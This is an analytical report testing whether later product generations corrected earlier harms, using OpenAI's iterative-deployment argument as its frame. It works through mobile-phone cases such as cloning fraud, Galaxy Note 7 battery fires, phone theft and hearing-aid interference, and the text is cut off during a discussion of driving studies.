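# Were the Early Harms of Consumer Technologies Corrected in Later Generations?

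## The claim that later versions fix earlier harms, and how to test it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in successive versions, so that developers learn from real use and society has time to adapt. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has defended the practice in several public statements. Part of its defence is the prediction that developers will discover the harms one version causes and reduce them in a later one.

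Older consumer technologies offer a way to check that prediction. Mobile phones, recommender systems (software that chooses and orders what each user sees), social media and the first chatbots reached the public with faults. Each then went through many product generations, meaning new device models, major software versions, replaced ranking systems or new AI models. Their makers had the same chance to learn from public use that AI developers now ask for, and there is a record of what they did with it.

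### What OpenAI has claimed

An early form of the argument rests on experience with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. The company had worried most about political influence operations. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it later caught hundreds of actors misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. By this account, OpenAI learned things from the release that research alone could not have taught it.

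OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, published on April 5, 2023, states the claim more fully. It holds that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company tests systems before release, and spent more than six months on GPT-4, but it says it cannot predict every way in which people will abuse them. So it releases new systems gradually, to a widening group of people, and makes "continuous improvements based on the lessons we learn". It also argues that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people contribute better to the debate about these tools when they have used them first-hand.

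In 2025 OpenAI gave a rationale for its policy of iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two pictures of the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. On the discontinuous picture, AI jumps at a single moment from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can only practise for that moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI says it followed this picture when it at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. On the continuous picture, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI concludes from this second picture that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". People in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as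 a setback or a lesson depending on which picture they held, and the dispute over iterative deployment has continued since.

This argument depends on progress being continuous enough that lessons carry over from one model to the next and that people can survive the mistakes made at each step. OpenAI qualifies both assumptions. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and its list of possible failures runs up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It also says it may restrict some future models to trusted users or controlled settings. The statement does not discuss how the number of users can jump suddenly even when capability improves steadily, as when a product only slightly better than its predecessor goes from thousands of users to millions.

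Read fairly, the company's premise is that releasing a product, watching its effects and revising it will usually reduce harms, and soon enough to matter. This is the claim worth testing. The company doesn't make the stronger claim that every harm will be fixed, which a single counterexample would disprove.

### Four steps that can fail

A later version can repair the harm done by an earlier one only if people notice the harm and find its cause, the maker acts, and the fix arrives before the damage is large or permanent. OpenAI had trouble with several of these steps early on.

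Release helps most with noticing harms. The medical spam came to light because people were using the model on OpenAI's servers, where staff could see it. Slower and more diffuse harms can't be seen this way. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that existing tests often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice, that social impact was even harder to measure, and that its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered.

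A company can also notice a harm and get the cause wrong. OpenAI at first associated disinformation with long misleading articles, because people running influence operations had written such articles by hand, so it capped the length of the model's outputs. To its credit, OpenAI tested the caps and reported that a pilot study indicated they had little effect on violations of its policies. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger.

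Whether a maker corrects a harm depends a good deal on who suffers it. Customers much preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and that was less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to make the model safer. OpenAI warned that safety and sales will not always align. For example, fully automated copywriting can suit the people who buy it and still degrade the information that everybody else relies on. This is an external harm, which falls on someone other than the company that could prevent it, and the wish to please customers gives the company little reason to fix it.

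Timing also matters. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, observes that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. The article counts this as a success, but adds that catching up late works only if the environment does not collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

Because each step depends on the ones before it, the chances multiply. If each has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% is made up, but the arithmetic shows how a company could be fairly good at every step and still fail to correct most harms in time. Successive versions improve the odds, since a company that misdiagnoses a problem once can try again in the next release. But each retry takes time,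 and people continue to be harmed in the meantime.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The classic reason for pessimism about later fixes comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British historian of science David Collingridge. He wrote that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

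Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later anyone could see these effects, but changing course had become very hard. Collingridge attributed the difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first one, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a successful product also gathers political constituencies with an interest in keeping it as it is.

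Software can have one of these two kinds of rigidity without the other. A company can change a ranking formula or replace a model overnight for all its users, which no carmaker could do. But the revenue and habits that have formed around the old version may be as hard to change as a motorway. So if makers of consumer software failed to correct a harm, the reason is probably commercial rather than technical.

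Collingridge's remedy looks a lot like iterative deployment. Since he thought early prediction futile, he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and at little expense, do little harm, and can be fixed quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his advice, which included keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment as it develops. By that standard, a maker that releases a product in versions also has to keep it easy to correct as it grows, even though growth makes correction more expensive.

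Croy raises a serious objection to the remedy. Correctability costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires predicting how frequent and how severe the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, the effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908.

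The record since 1980 mostly supports him. Industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that this refutes the strongest form of the dilemma. More usefully, the article distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. Control tends to work when the mechanism of harm is familiar, even if the product is new, and to work badly when the harm depends on how people respond to the product or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability. A rough prediction to test against the cases is that makers will fix an overheating battery sooner and more completely than a feed that changes what people believe.

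According to the article, understanding of the risks in complex systems such as nuclear reactors improves as operators gain experience with stable, standardised designs, and worsens after each major innovation. This is awkward for AI developers because iterative deployment is supposed to let them learn from experience, but it also involves replacing the design every few months.

### Why the maker acted

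When a maker does correct a harm, the implications for AI depend on why it acted. If engineers saw the problem in use and fixed it unprompted, events went roughly as OpenAI argues they should. If a court or regulator forced the fix, then releasing the product only revealed the problem, and anyone who cites the case as a precedent for AI has to explain which court or regulator will force such fixes in AI.

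These motives fall into four kinds. Regulation covers binding rules and the credible threat of them. Litigation covers lawsuits and the settlements that end them. Competition covers the loss of customers or advertisers, and rivals who sell something safer. The fourth kind is engineering that a company undertakes on its own initiative, without any of the other three motives. Bad publicity has no category of its own because it usually works by threatening sales or inviting new laws. Distinguishing these motives is compatible with OpenAI's position, since OpenAI called in 2023 for effective governance of AI at a global scale, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

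### The five-part record

Comparing a phone battery with a chatbot requires the same facts about each. Five are enough:

1. The first public evidence of harm, with its date. Outsiders can rarely establish when a company privately knew.
2. The first fix, meaning the earliest change to the product that the maker intended to reduce the harm. The gap between these two dates gives the delay.
3. The measured change in the harm after the fix.
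4. The pressure behind the fix.
5. Whether the fix lasted.

In this report, a correction is a measured fall in a harm that follows a change to the product. An announced change does not count if its effect was never measured. A correction is lasting if it is still in place and still working after the pressure that produced it has eased.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected history in a similar way. Experts on a range of environmental, occupational and consumer hazards each dated the early warnings, analysed how people had used or ignored them, and described the costs and benefits that followed. The main addition here is the last entry, which checks whether a fix lasted, because a company can reverse a software change as easily as it made it.

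The third entry is complicated because exposure per user can fall while total exposure rises. Imagine a video service with 100 million users who each see an average of ten harmful videos a month, or one billion exposures in total. The company changes its software and the average falls to six, a drop of 40%, but the number of users doubles over the same period. Total exposure therefore rises by 20%, to 1.2 billion a month.

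If exposure per user falls by a fraction *r* while the number of users grows by a factor of *g*, total exposure changes by a factor of *g*(1 − *r*). The total falls only when *g* is less than 1/(1 − *r*). For example, if exposure per user falls by 40%, total exposure still rises if the number of users grows by more than about 67%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Without the change, 200 million users would have seen two billion harmful videos. The engineers prevented 800 million of those exposures, so it would be unfair to say that their fix failed. But the total harm to the public is still greater than when the problem first appeared. A defender of iterative deployment needs to show improvement on both measures, because part of the case for it is that harm stays small while developers learn.

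Companies tend to report the rate of harm. In 2023, for example, OpenAI stated that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. If the number of such requests grew more than about 5.6-fold, GPT-4 would still give more forbidden answers in total. Environmental policy has faced the same problem for decades, as activity has grown while the burden per unit of activity has fallen. *Social Control of Technological Risks* judges that the two trends have roughly cancelled out, perhaps slightly in the environment's favour.

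### How the record can mislead

The most common error is to count announcements as fixes. Companies publish their changes far more readily than the results, so a history based on press releases will show steady improvement. OpenAI's length caps would have looked like a fix in such a history. Even a measured result like the 82% figure describes how a model responds to requests for forbidden material, not how many people were harmed.

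A fall in harm also proves little without a comparison group. Suppose weekly complaints about an app drop from 100 to 70 after an update. If complaints from similar users who never received the update dropped from 100 to 75 over the same weeks, the update explains only about five of the 30 fewer complaints. The other 25 might have stopped because news coverage faded, people got used to the app, or the users it bothered most left. Good comparisons are scarce because companies usually update everyone at once. The best substitutes are comparisons between places where a law applied and neighbouring places where it did not, or experiments in which the company withheld the update from some users.

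It is even harder to tell what caused a fix when several pressures arrive together. Lawsuits, draft laws and the loss of advertisers tend to follow a scandal within months of one another, and a company that changes its product during that time has good reason to present the change as its own idea. Dates help somewhat, because a fix that precedes any legal threat cannot be a response to one, although companies do act in anticipation of laws that have not taken effect. Internal documents help more, when a court or a whistleblower makes them public. Many entries will have to name two pressures and leave open which mattered more.

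The choice of cases also biases the record. People remember scandals, so famous cases over-represent harms that were severe, prolonged or visually striking, and under-represent routine faults that engineers fixed quickly. This makes iterative deployment look worse than it should. Harms that nobody noticed are missing from any list of cases, which biases the record in the opposite direction. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger. A tally of famous cases can therefore show how corrections happen and what tends to delay them, but it is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the next harm will be fixed.

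### A harm that nobody has established: radiation from phones

The last mistake to avoid is crediting or blaming a maker over a harm that may not exist. Mobile phones are the standard example. In 2011 the World Health Organization's (WHO) cancer research agency classified the radio waves that phones emit as possibly carcinogenic, on limited evidence. A 2013 European Environment Agency volume then included a chapter by Hardell, Carlberg and Gee on phones and brain tumours, under the heading of early warnings.

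The human evidence since then is largely reassuring. *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024), a review commissioned by the WHO, pooled 63 articles from 1994 to 2022, with participants from 22 countries. The risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, was 1.01 times as high in mobile phone users as in non-users and irregular users (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13). Risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. The large risks some earlier studies had reported were also incompatible with actual brain cancer rates in several countries. The reviewers concluded, with moderate certainty, that mobile phone use likely does not raise the risk of brain tumours.

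Animal studies left the question open. A companion review by Mevissen and colleagues, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* (2025), reported high-certainty evidence of gliomas and of a rare heart tumour in exposed male rats, based in each case on two long-term experiments. Verbeek and colleagues, who introduced all twelve reviews in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses for the WHO assessment of health effects* (2025), were unusually blunt about this one. They wrote that it had departed from its published protocol and had inferred an effect wherever two studies found one, disregarding null results from others.

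Two coordinated experiments in Korea and Japan, reported in January 2026, were designed to reproduce the most influential positive finding, from a US government study. Each compared groups of 70 rats, with one group exposed for more than 18 hours a day over two years at fifty times Australia's whole-body limit for the public. Neither found a significant increase in tumours, according to ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026). ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency, employs Karipidis, so its endorsement adds little independent support for the human review. The agency acknowledges that groups of 70 may be too small to detect a slight rise in a rare cancer.

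The safety of radiofrequency radiation is still disputed. In *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025), critics of the project argue that the twelve reviews "provide no assurance of safety". Animal studies do point to a large adverse effect on male fertility, but Verbeek and colleagues rate the evidence from the few human studies as very low in certainty. When they wrote in August 2025, a separate WHO group had not yet combined the human and animal findings into an overall verdict. In September 2026 the US health department asked the public for information, including personal stories of harm from phones and other devices. A bioengineer whom Pappas interviewed for *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (2026) expects this method to do almost nothing to answer the question.

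The best current estimate is that phones did not cause brain cancer, so there was no such harm to correct. If a manufacturer had halved its phones' emissions and brain cancer rates had stayed flat, a historian might have wrongly counted the case as a successful or a failed correction. Researchers needed about three decades of studies to reach this estimate for a product with billions of users.

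## Mobile phones: cloning fraud, battery fires and theft

Phones have also done harm that nobody disputes, and in three cases the financial losses fell on different parties. In the 1990s criminals copied the identities of phones, and the network companies lost the money. In 2016 the batteries of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 burned customers, and Samsung lost billions of dollars withdrawing the phone. When a thief takes a phone, the owner bears the loss and usually buys another one. The industry dealt thoroughly with cloning and quickly with the Note 7, but took more than a decade to do much about theft.

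### Cloned phones

The first American cellular networks, which opened in 1983, were analogue and had a weak way of identifying customers. Each phone regularly broadcast its telephone number and factory serial number, and the network billed the account that matched the pair. Criminals learned to pick up both numbers by radio and program them into a second phone, called a clone, whose calls were then billed to the first customer. Cloning became a significant problem in 1990, according to industry testimony in *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997), the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing. In one case, Secret Service agents in Florida arrested a man who was selling calls to the Middle East on numbers stolen in New York, and seized some 26,000 account numbers.

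Carriers, the companies that run the networks, generally cancelled the false charges and absorbed the loss, although some of it presumably reached customers through higher prices. Nobody knows exactly how large the loss was. For 1996 alone, the Secret Service put it at $650 million, the House Judiciary Committee's *Wireless Telephone Protection Act* (1998) put it at $710 million, and the industry's trade association later put it at more than $800 million. All three figures came from the industry, but even the lowest was a strong reason to act.

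The carriers' first tools only detected fraud. Software would flag a phone that made calls in, for example, New York at 1:00 and Miami at 1:20, and the carrier would cut off its service, often a day or two after the cloning. Later tools blocked calls from cloned phones. One, radio fingerprinting, came from the military and recognised each handset by small peculiarities in its signal. The trade association testified that fingerprinting had cut cloning by up to 80% in some large cities.

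The most powerful tool was authentication, which relies on a secret key that the phone and the network share but never transmit. When the phone tries to make a call, the network sends it a number as a challenge. The phone combines the number with the key and sends back the result, and the network does the same calculation and checks that the answers match. An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange still cannot place a call, because the next challenge will be different.

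Authentication required new handsets as well as new network equipment, so it spread only as fast as people replaced their phones. In September 1997, two years after phones that could support it went on sale, they made up about 30% of the phones in use. Nearly all new phones could support it, so the share was bound to rise. Defenders of iterative deployment describe a similar process.

Gregson (1999), in *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?*, reported trade association figures showing that fraud losses fell from more than $800 million, or 4% of revenue, at the end of 1996 to about $150 million, or less than 0.5% of revenue, in 1998. The total fell by about four-fifths, and the share of revenue by even more, while the industry kept growing. Kyl, the senator who sponsored the 1998 law against cloning equipment, gave a higher 1998 loss of just under $300 million on his page *Cellular Telephone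 Protection Act*. Even using that figure and the lowest estimate for 1996, losses more than halved in two years.

Some specialists doubted that overall fraud was falling. One told Gregson that call prices had dropped, so the same number of stolen minutes counted as a smaller loss. Carriers were also recording some fraud as ordinary bad debt, especially subscription fraud, in which someone opens an account under a false identity and never pays. The trade association expected total losses to stay flat in 1999, as subscription fraud grew and cloning shrank. The industry later estimated losses from subscription fraud at more than $150 million a year, about twice their apparent level in 1998.

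That looks like some displacement from one crime to another, though it could also reflect the growing number of customers. *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) found little sign of displacement to other kinds of phone fraud and concluded that technical measures had virtually eliminated cloning by the end of the decade. The doubts about bad debt mostly concern subscription fraud, so they barely weaken the finding about cloning.

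Regulation was present throughout, but it probably wasn't the main reason cloning fraud fell. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, had a rule meant to make serial numbers harder to alter in phones submitted for approval after January 1, 1995. It repealed the rule as unnecessary in 2002 because the industry had developed "other more effective anti-fraud measures" (Federal Register, 2002). In April 1998, Congress made it easier to convict people who possessed cloning equipment, but the House committee had already reported that the industry expected lower losses for 1997, largely because of its own technology. The law may have helped afterwards, but it can't explain why losses began to fall.

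Cloning was therefore stopped mainly by engineering that the carriers undertook to protect their own revenue. Drug dealers had also used cloned phones, sometimes several in a day, to defeat police wiretaps. This did not harm the carriers, but the same technology made it harder to do.

Carriers with less incentive to stop cloning did less about it. The trade association's head of fraud told Gregson that a small carrier would hardly spend $10,000 on equipment to solve a $2,000 problem. But phones cloned from a large carrier's customers still worked on the small carrier's unprotected network, so the small carrier saved money partly at the large carrier's expense. In RCR Wireless' *With Help of Authentication, Wireless Fraud Is on the Decline*, a security manager at a carrier in Georgia described pressure from larger companies for this reason, and his company eventually installed authentication.

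Schneier, in *Cell Phone Companies and Security*, describes a contrasting case in Canada, where a Rogers Wireless customer whose bill was typically $75 received one for $12,237.60 after someone cloned her phone. Rogers had software that detected abnormal use, but it did not cut off such phones for fear of annoying customers, and it maintained that she had to pay. One case doesn't establish how carriers behave in general, but it fits the idea that they act on fraud when they bear the loss.

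Losses from cloning fraud fell clearly about seven years after the first significant cases. The correction has lasted because authentication became a normal part of how networks recognise phones, and carriers would save little by removing it. The old analogue networks stayed in service partly because an FCC rule required carriers to maintain them. In 2002 the FCC decided to end that requirement after five more years, partly because some people with hearing disabilities still lacked digital alternatives.

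### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung put the Galaxy Note 7 on sale on August 19, 2016, and reports of fires followed almost at once. On September 2 it announced a worldwide exchange of 2.5 million phones. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, announced the official American recall on September 15. Its notice, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016), listed 92 reports of overheating in the United States, 26 of burns and 55 of property damage.

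Customers could take a refund or a new Note 7 with a battery from another supplier, but some of the replacements also caught fire. By October 10 carriers and retailers had stopped selling the phone and handing it out as a replacement. Kaye (2016) praised them for this on behalf of the CPSC in *Press Statement From Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*. Samsung stopped production, sales and exchanges on October 10, 52 days after launch.

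A second recall on October 13 covered all 1.9 million phones sold in the United States, including the replacements. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) counted 96 reports of overheating, 23 of them new since September 15. Adding those 23 to the earlier 92 would give 115, and the count of burns had also dropped from 26 to 13, so someone had presumably discarded or reclassified some early reports. On the later count, roughly one phone in 20,000 had overheated within two months.

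Samsung made an understandable mistake when it replaced the first Galaxy Note7 phones. It had found a fault that was enough to cause the first fires, and wrongly inferred that a battery without that fault was safe. Humrick (2017) explained in *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires* that the first supplier's battery was indeed faulty. Its pouch left too little room at one corner, which bent the negative electrodes and strained the thin separator between them and the positive ones. If the separator failed, the battery short-circuited. The second supplier's battery had enough room but an unrelated fault. Poor welding had left sharp points that could pierce through to the neighbouring electrode, and some batteries also lacked a strip of protective tape. Both designs packed a lot of energy into a small space, which made any short circuit more dangerous.

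Samsung used more than 700 engineers to find both causes. It tested 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries in a purpose-built facility and hired outside laboratories. The regulator, the CPSC, could do nothing comparable. Kaye (2017), in *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, said that Samsung had assigned more people to the problem than the CPSC employed in total. The CPSC was still conducting its own investigation, but the public explanation depended heavily on work that Samsung had paid for.

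Samsung then introduced an eight-point battery check that included extreme testing and X-ray inspection. It also left more space around the battery, added brackets to protect it, and changed the charging software. Samsung planned to apply all of these measures to its next flagship phone, the Galaxy S8.

The recall clearly reduced the harm. By January 2017 the American response rate was 97%, far above that of many recalls, and the returned phones no longer put their owners at risk of fire. It is harder to establish how much the new checks contributed, because that would require fire rates for comparable phones made before and after the change. A flagship without a mass recall is encouraging, but most earlier flagships had no mass recall either, even without the new checks.

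Samsung began its exchange before the official recall, which suggests it acted partly on its own initiative, but American law already required companies to report such hazards, and burning phones can lead to lawsuits. Carriers and retailers added commercial pressure when they withdrew the phone. These pressures would be hard to rank, and perhaps the ranking doesn't matter much. The fires were visible, customers could identify the maker, and the company's losses grew with every week of delay, so all the pressures pushed Samsung to act.

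The wider industry moved more slowly. The voluntary standard for phone batteries dated from 2006 and was last revised in 2011, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Says Samsung Battery Fires Show Weak Standards* (2017). CPSC staff opened talks about a new revision soon after the recalls. In early 2018, Lee expected the revision to take about two years (*Status Report on High Energy Density Batteries Project*, 2018). IEEE (2021), the engineering body responsible for the standard, published the new version in August 2021, almost five years after the first recall. By then phone makers had released several more generations of phones.

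Kaye said in Spokane Public Radio's *As Batteries Keep Catching Fire, U.S. Safety Agency Prepares for Change* (2016) that standards are good at preventing a known problem from recurring, but that new problems develop in the meantime. Google's phones were a later example. In January 2025 Google sent a software update to the Pixel 4a, a phone from 2020, to reduce the risk of overheating, and in July it did the same for the Pixel 6a, from 2022. Google's *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) made the update mandatory. On affected phones, the update reduces battery capacity and charging performance after 400 charge cycles. Someone who fully charges a phone every day would reach that number in about 13 months.

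Product Safety Australia, the government's recall site, records serious burn injuries from the Pixel 6a. Google could send these phones a software fix without asking owners to post them back, but Samsung could not fix a badly shaped battery this way. Google's fix took away some of what customers had paid for, and it may not have been enough. Android Authority's *A fifth Pixel 6a just caught fire* (2025) reported a fire after the update, though its evidence was weak, a single owner's account on an internet forum. A fault that appears only as a battery ages is also harder to catch at the factory. The Note 7's faults were corrected for good, in that almost all the phones are gone, but the general problem of phone batteries overheating was not.

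### Stolen phones

Carriers lost money on each cloned call, but when a phone is stolen, the loss falls on the owner. The manufacturer may sell a replacement, and the carrier keeps the customer and may also sell insurance, though neither company wants its customers robbed.

In January 2002 the British government published a study estimating that thieves had stolen about 710,000 phones in the United Kingdom the previous year. British networks began sharing lists of stolen handsets in 2002 so that all of them could refuse service to those phones, and American carriers agreed to build a similar database in 2012. But networks abroad may not check these lists, so a blocked phone keeps most of its value if someone exports it.

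A remote lock is harder to evade because it disables the phone everywhere. In 2013 George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, and Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, campaigned for manufacturers to build one in. That November Gascón said he had seen emails indicating that carriers had refused Samsung's proposal to preinstall such software, and he suspected they wanted to protect their insurance income. The carriers' trade association argued instead that hackers might use the feature to disable other people's phones. That risk was real, but carriers still sold iPhones with a lock.

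Apple released Activation Lock in September 2013 with iOS 7, a new version of the iPhone's operating system. It ties a phone to its owner's Apple account. Even if a thief erases the phone, Apple's servers will not reactivate it without the account password. At first it protected only people who had switched on a feature for finding lost phones. A year later, iOS 8 switched it on by default during set-up.

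Minnesota passed the first American law on remote locks in May 2014, and California followed in August. Both applied to smartphones made from July 2015. Minnesota required only that a lock be available, while California required the phone to prompt its owner to enable one during set-up. Apple introduced its lock before either law passed, but during the prosecutors' campaign. It announced the lock three days before the prosecutors held an industry summit in New York. Engineering and the threat of regulation can both reasonably be credited. The laws probably mattered more for makers that had not yet acted.

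The prosecutors' early figures showed that iPhone robberies in San Francisco fell by 38% and thefts of Apple devices in London fell by 24% in the six months after Activation Lock appeared, compared with the six months before. In New York, robberies of Apple products fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014 compared with the same months of 2013. Over the first full year, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts in London fell by half.

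Crime was falling anyway, so these numbers are weaker evidence for the lock than they seem. Robberies of all kinds in New York fell by about 14% in 2014. But that figure isn't an independent baseline, because so many robberies involved phones that a successful lock would itself have lowered the total.

Phones without Apple's lock make a better comparison. Over the same early periods, robberies of Samsung phones rose by 12% in San Francisco and by more than 40% in New York, and thefts of Samsung phones rose by 3% in London. A general decline in crime would have reduced thefts of both brands, so the lock very probably had an effect. But if thieves switched from iPhones to Samsung phones, the gap between the brands overstates the benefit. Suppose the lock deters 100 iPhone thefts, and in 30 of those cases the thief takes a Samsung phone instead. The gap widens by 130 thefts, but the lock has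 prevented only 70. Changes in each brand's popularity could also have affected the figures. The lock probably caused a substantial part of the fall in iPhone theft and a smaller part of the fall in phone theft overall.

Phone theft later rose again, at least in Britain. The national crime survey estimated that thieves snatched phones or bags from 78,000 people in England and Wales in the year to March 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. In London, the Metropolitan Police recorded about 64,000 phone thefts in 2023 and about 80,000 in 2024. Activation Lock was in place throughout, and far more people had it than in 2013.

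Thieves had found ways to profit despite the lock. Repairers will buy the screen, cameras and other parts of a locked phone. Some buyers abroad send the owner fake messages that appear to come from Apple to obtain the password that removes the lock. A thief on a bicycle who snatches a phone while its owner is using it gets it unlocked, and may be able to open banking apps. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police announced that it had broken up a network suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in a year.

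Apple and Google have responded to each of these methods. In January 2024 Apple introduced Stolen Device Protection, which requires a face or fingerprint scan, and for some changes an hour's delay, to alter important settings away from familiar places. Later that year it extended Activation Lock to individual parts, so that a repaired iPhone can detect a component taken from a locked one. Google added software that locks an Android phone when its sensors detect the sudden movement of being snatched. Users at first had to turn on Stolen Device Protection themselves, so it did not protect those who never found the setting.

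British police and members of parliament want the companies to go further and block stolen phones from their cloud services worldwide, which would make an intact stolen phone much less useful. At a parliamentary hearing in June 2025, Apple was wary of this, partly because people might falsely report phones as stolen. The Metropolitan Police reported fewer phone thefts in 2025 than in 2024, but it had also stepped up its operations against thieves and smugglers, so the drop can't be attributed to the new locks alone.

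## Mobile phones: hearing-aid interference and use while driving

Digital mobile networks helped carriers stop phone cloning, but their interference with hearing aids kept many wearers from using the phones. American regulators made the industry fix this over about three decades. Researchers have known for even longer that phoning while driving is dangerous, and no later generation of phones has clearly reduced the danger.

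### A buzz in the hearing aid

Analogue phones transmitted continuously, but many digital phones of the 1990s transmitted in short bursts, about 217 a second in GSM, the system most of the world adopted. The wiring in a hearing aid could pick up these bursts like an aerial, and the wearer heard a buzz over the caller's voice. According to an FCC announcement reprinted by AudiologyOnline, the interference could be bad enough to prevent people with hearing aids from using wireless phones.

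Congress had already dealt with a similar problem on wired phones. The Hearing Aid Compatibility Act of 1988 required them to work with hearing aids by 1989 but exempted mobile phones, as Strauss explained in *Digital Wireless HAC Proceeding* (2003). Congress told the FCC to lift or narrow the exemption if the change was in the public interest and technically feasible, the exemption was harming people with hearing loss, and compatibility would not make phones too expensive to sell.

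A history from Gallaudet University Press records that in May 1989 the FCC promised to review the exemption at least every five years. It also says that in 1992 an industry veteran called a consumer advocate to warn her about the coming digital services. Advocates petitioned the FCC to revoke the exemption in 1995, but the FCC did not narrow it until July 10, 2003. The *Separate Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell* notes that the exemption had by then stood for fifteen years. Any reviews before then had changed nothing for Americans who used hearing aids, who numbered at least 6 million by the FCC's (2003) estimate.

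The new rule required half of the digital handset models that each maker and carrier offered to meet a limit on interference by February 18, 2008. Some companies objected, but the FCC kept the requirement in 2005 because they had given no information that justified a change. The deadline fell on the day carriers' duty to run analogue networks expired, so people who had depended on analogue phones could switch to digital ones that met the limit.

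Benton Institute's *FCC Charts Course to Comprehensive Hearing Aid Compatibility* describes a 2016 order that then raised the required share to 66% after a two-year transition for manufacturers, with a further increase to follow. In October 2024 the FCC voted unanimously to require compatibility in every model. After a transition period, companies must drop any incompatible model, without exception, according to TLP's *FCC Adopts R&O Requiring 100% HAC* (2024).

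Under the 2024 rule, a hearing aid's microphone must be able to pick up sound from every phone model's speaker without too much interference. Every model must also offer a more direct connection. CAICT's *USA*, a summary from a Chinese telecommunications institute, reports that at least 85% of models must connect through a magnetic coil in the hearing aid and at least 15% through Bluetooth.

The last parts of the rule, which involve paperwork that the White House budget office had to approve, took effect on January 26, 2026, according to the FCC's *Achieving 100% Wireless Handset Model Hearing Aid Compatibility*. In August 2025, the FCC extended a waiver that lets manufacturers certify new models under a temporary volume-control standard.

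This looks like a lasting correction, but the evidence is less direct than for cloning. The benchmarks count models that pass a laboratory test, and a company could meet a 50% benchmark with phones that few people bought. A better measure would be how many hearing-aid users still heard a buzz. Newer networks replaced GSM and its pulsed signal, and hearing-aid makers improved their shielding, which probably also helped. The rule is probably the main reason the early compatible models appeared, since makers could have sold such models voluntarily during the years they were exempt.

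The industry also became more cooperative. According to Hearing Review, the FCC credited the 2024 rule to a task force of manufacturers, carriers, researchers and advocates for people with hearing loss, who had worked for years to reach a consensus. By then most models already had to comply, so the last step would have cost much less than the first. But the rule for all models came 29 years after the 1995 petition.

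### How dangerous is a phone call at the wheel?

Experiments on phone use while driving go back to 1969, fourteen years before the first American cellular network opened. By the mid-1990s, several experiments had found that phone use impaired some aspects of driving, while industry-sponsored surveys had found no increase in risk. Neither showed what happened when large numbers of people used phones on real roads.

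Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, compared each driver with the same driver on another day. This method, called a case-crossover design, removes the influence of age, eyesight, personality and anything else that stays fixed from day to day. Comparing drivers who phone with drivers who don't would be misleading, because people who phone at the wheel may also take other risks.

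The study covered 699 drivers in Toronto who had mobile phones and had been in collisions that caused substantial damage but no injuries. Billing records showed that 170 of them had used the phone in the ten minutes before the collision, 37 had used it in the same ten minutes the day before, and 13 had done both. Those 13 can't be used to compare the two days, so the comparison is between the 157 who phoned only before the collision and the 24 who phoned only the day before. Dividing 157 by 24 gives a relative risk of about 6.5.

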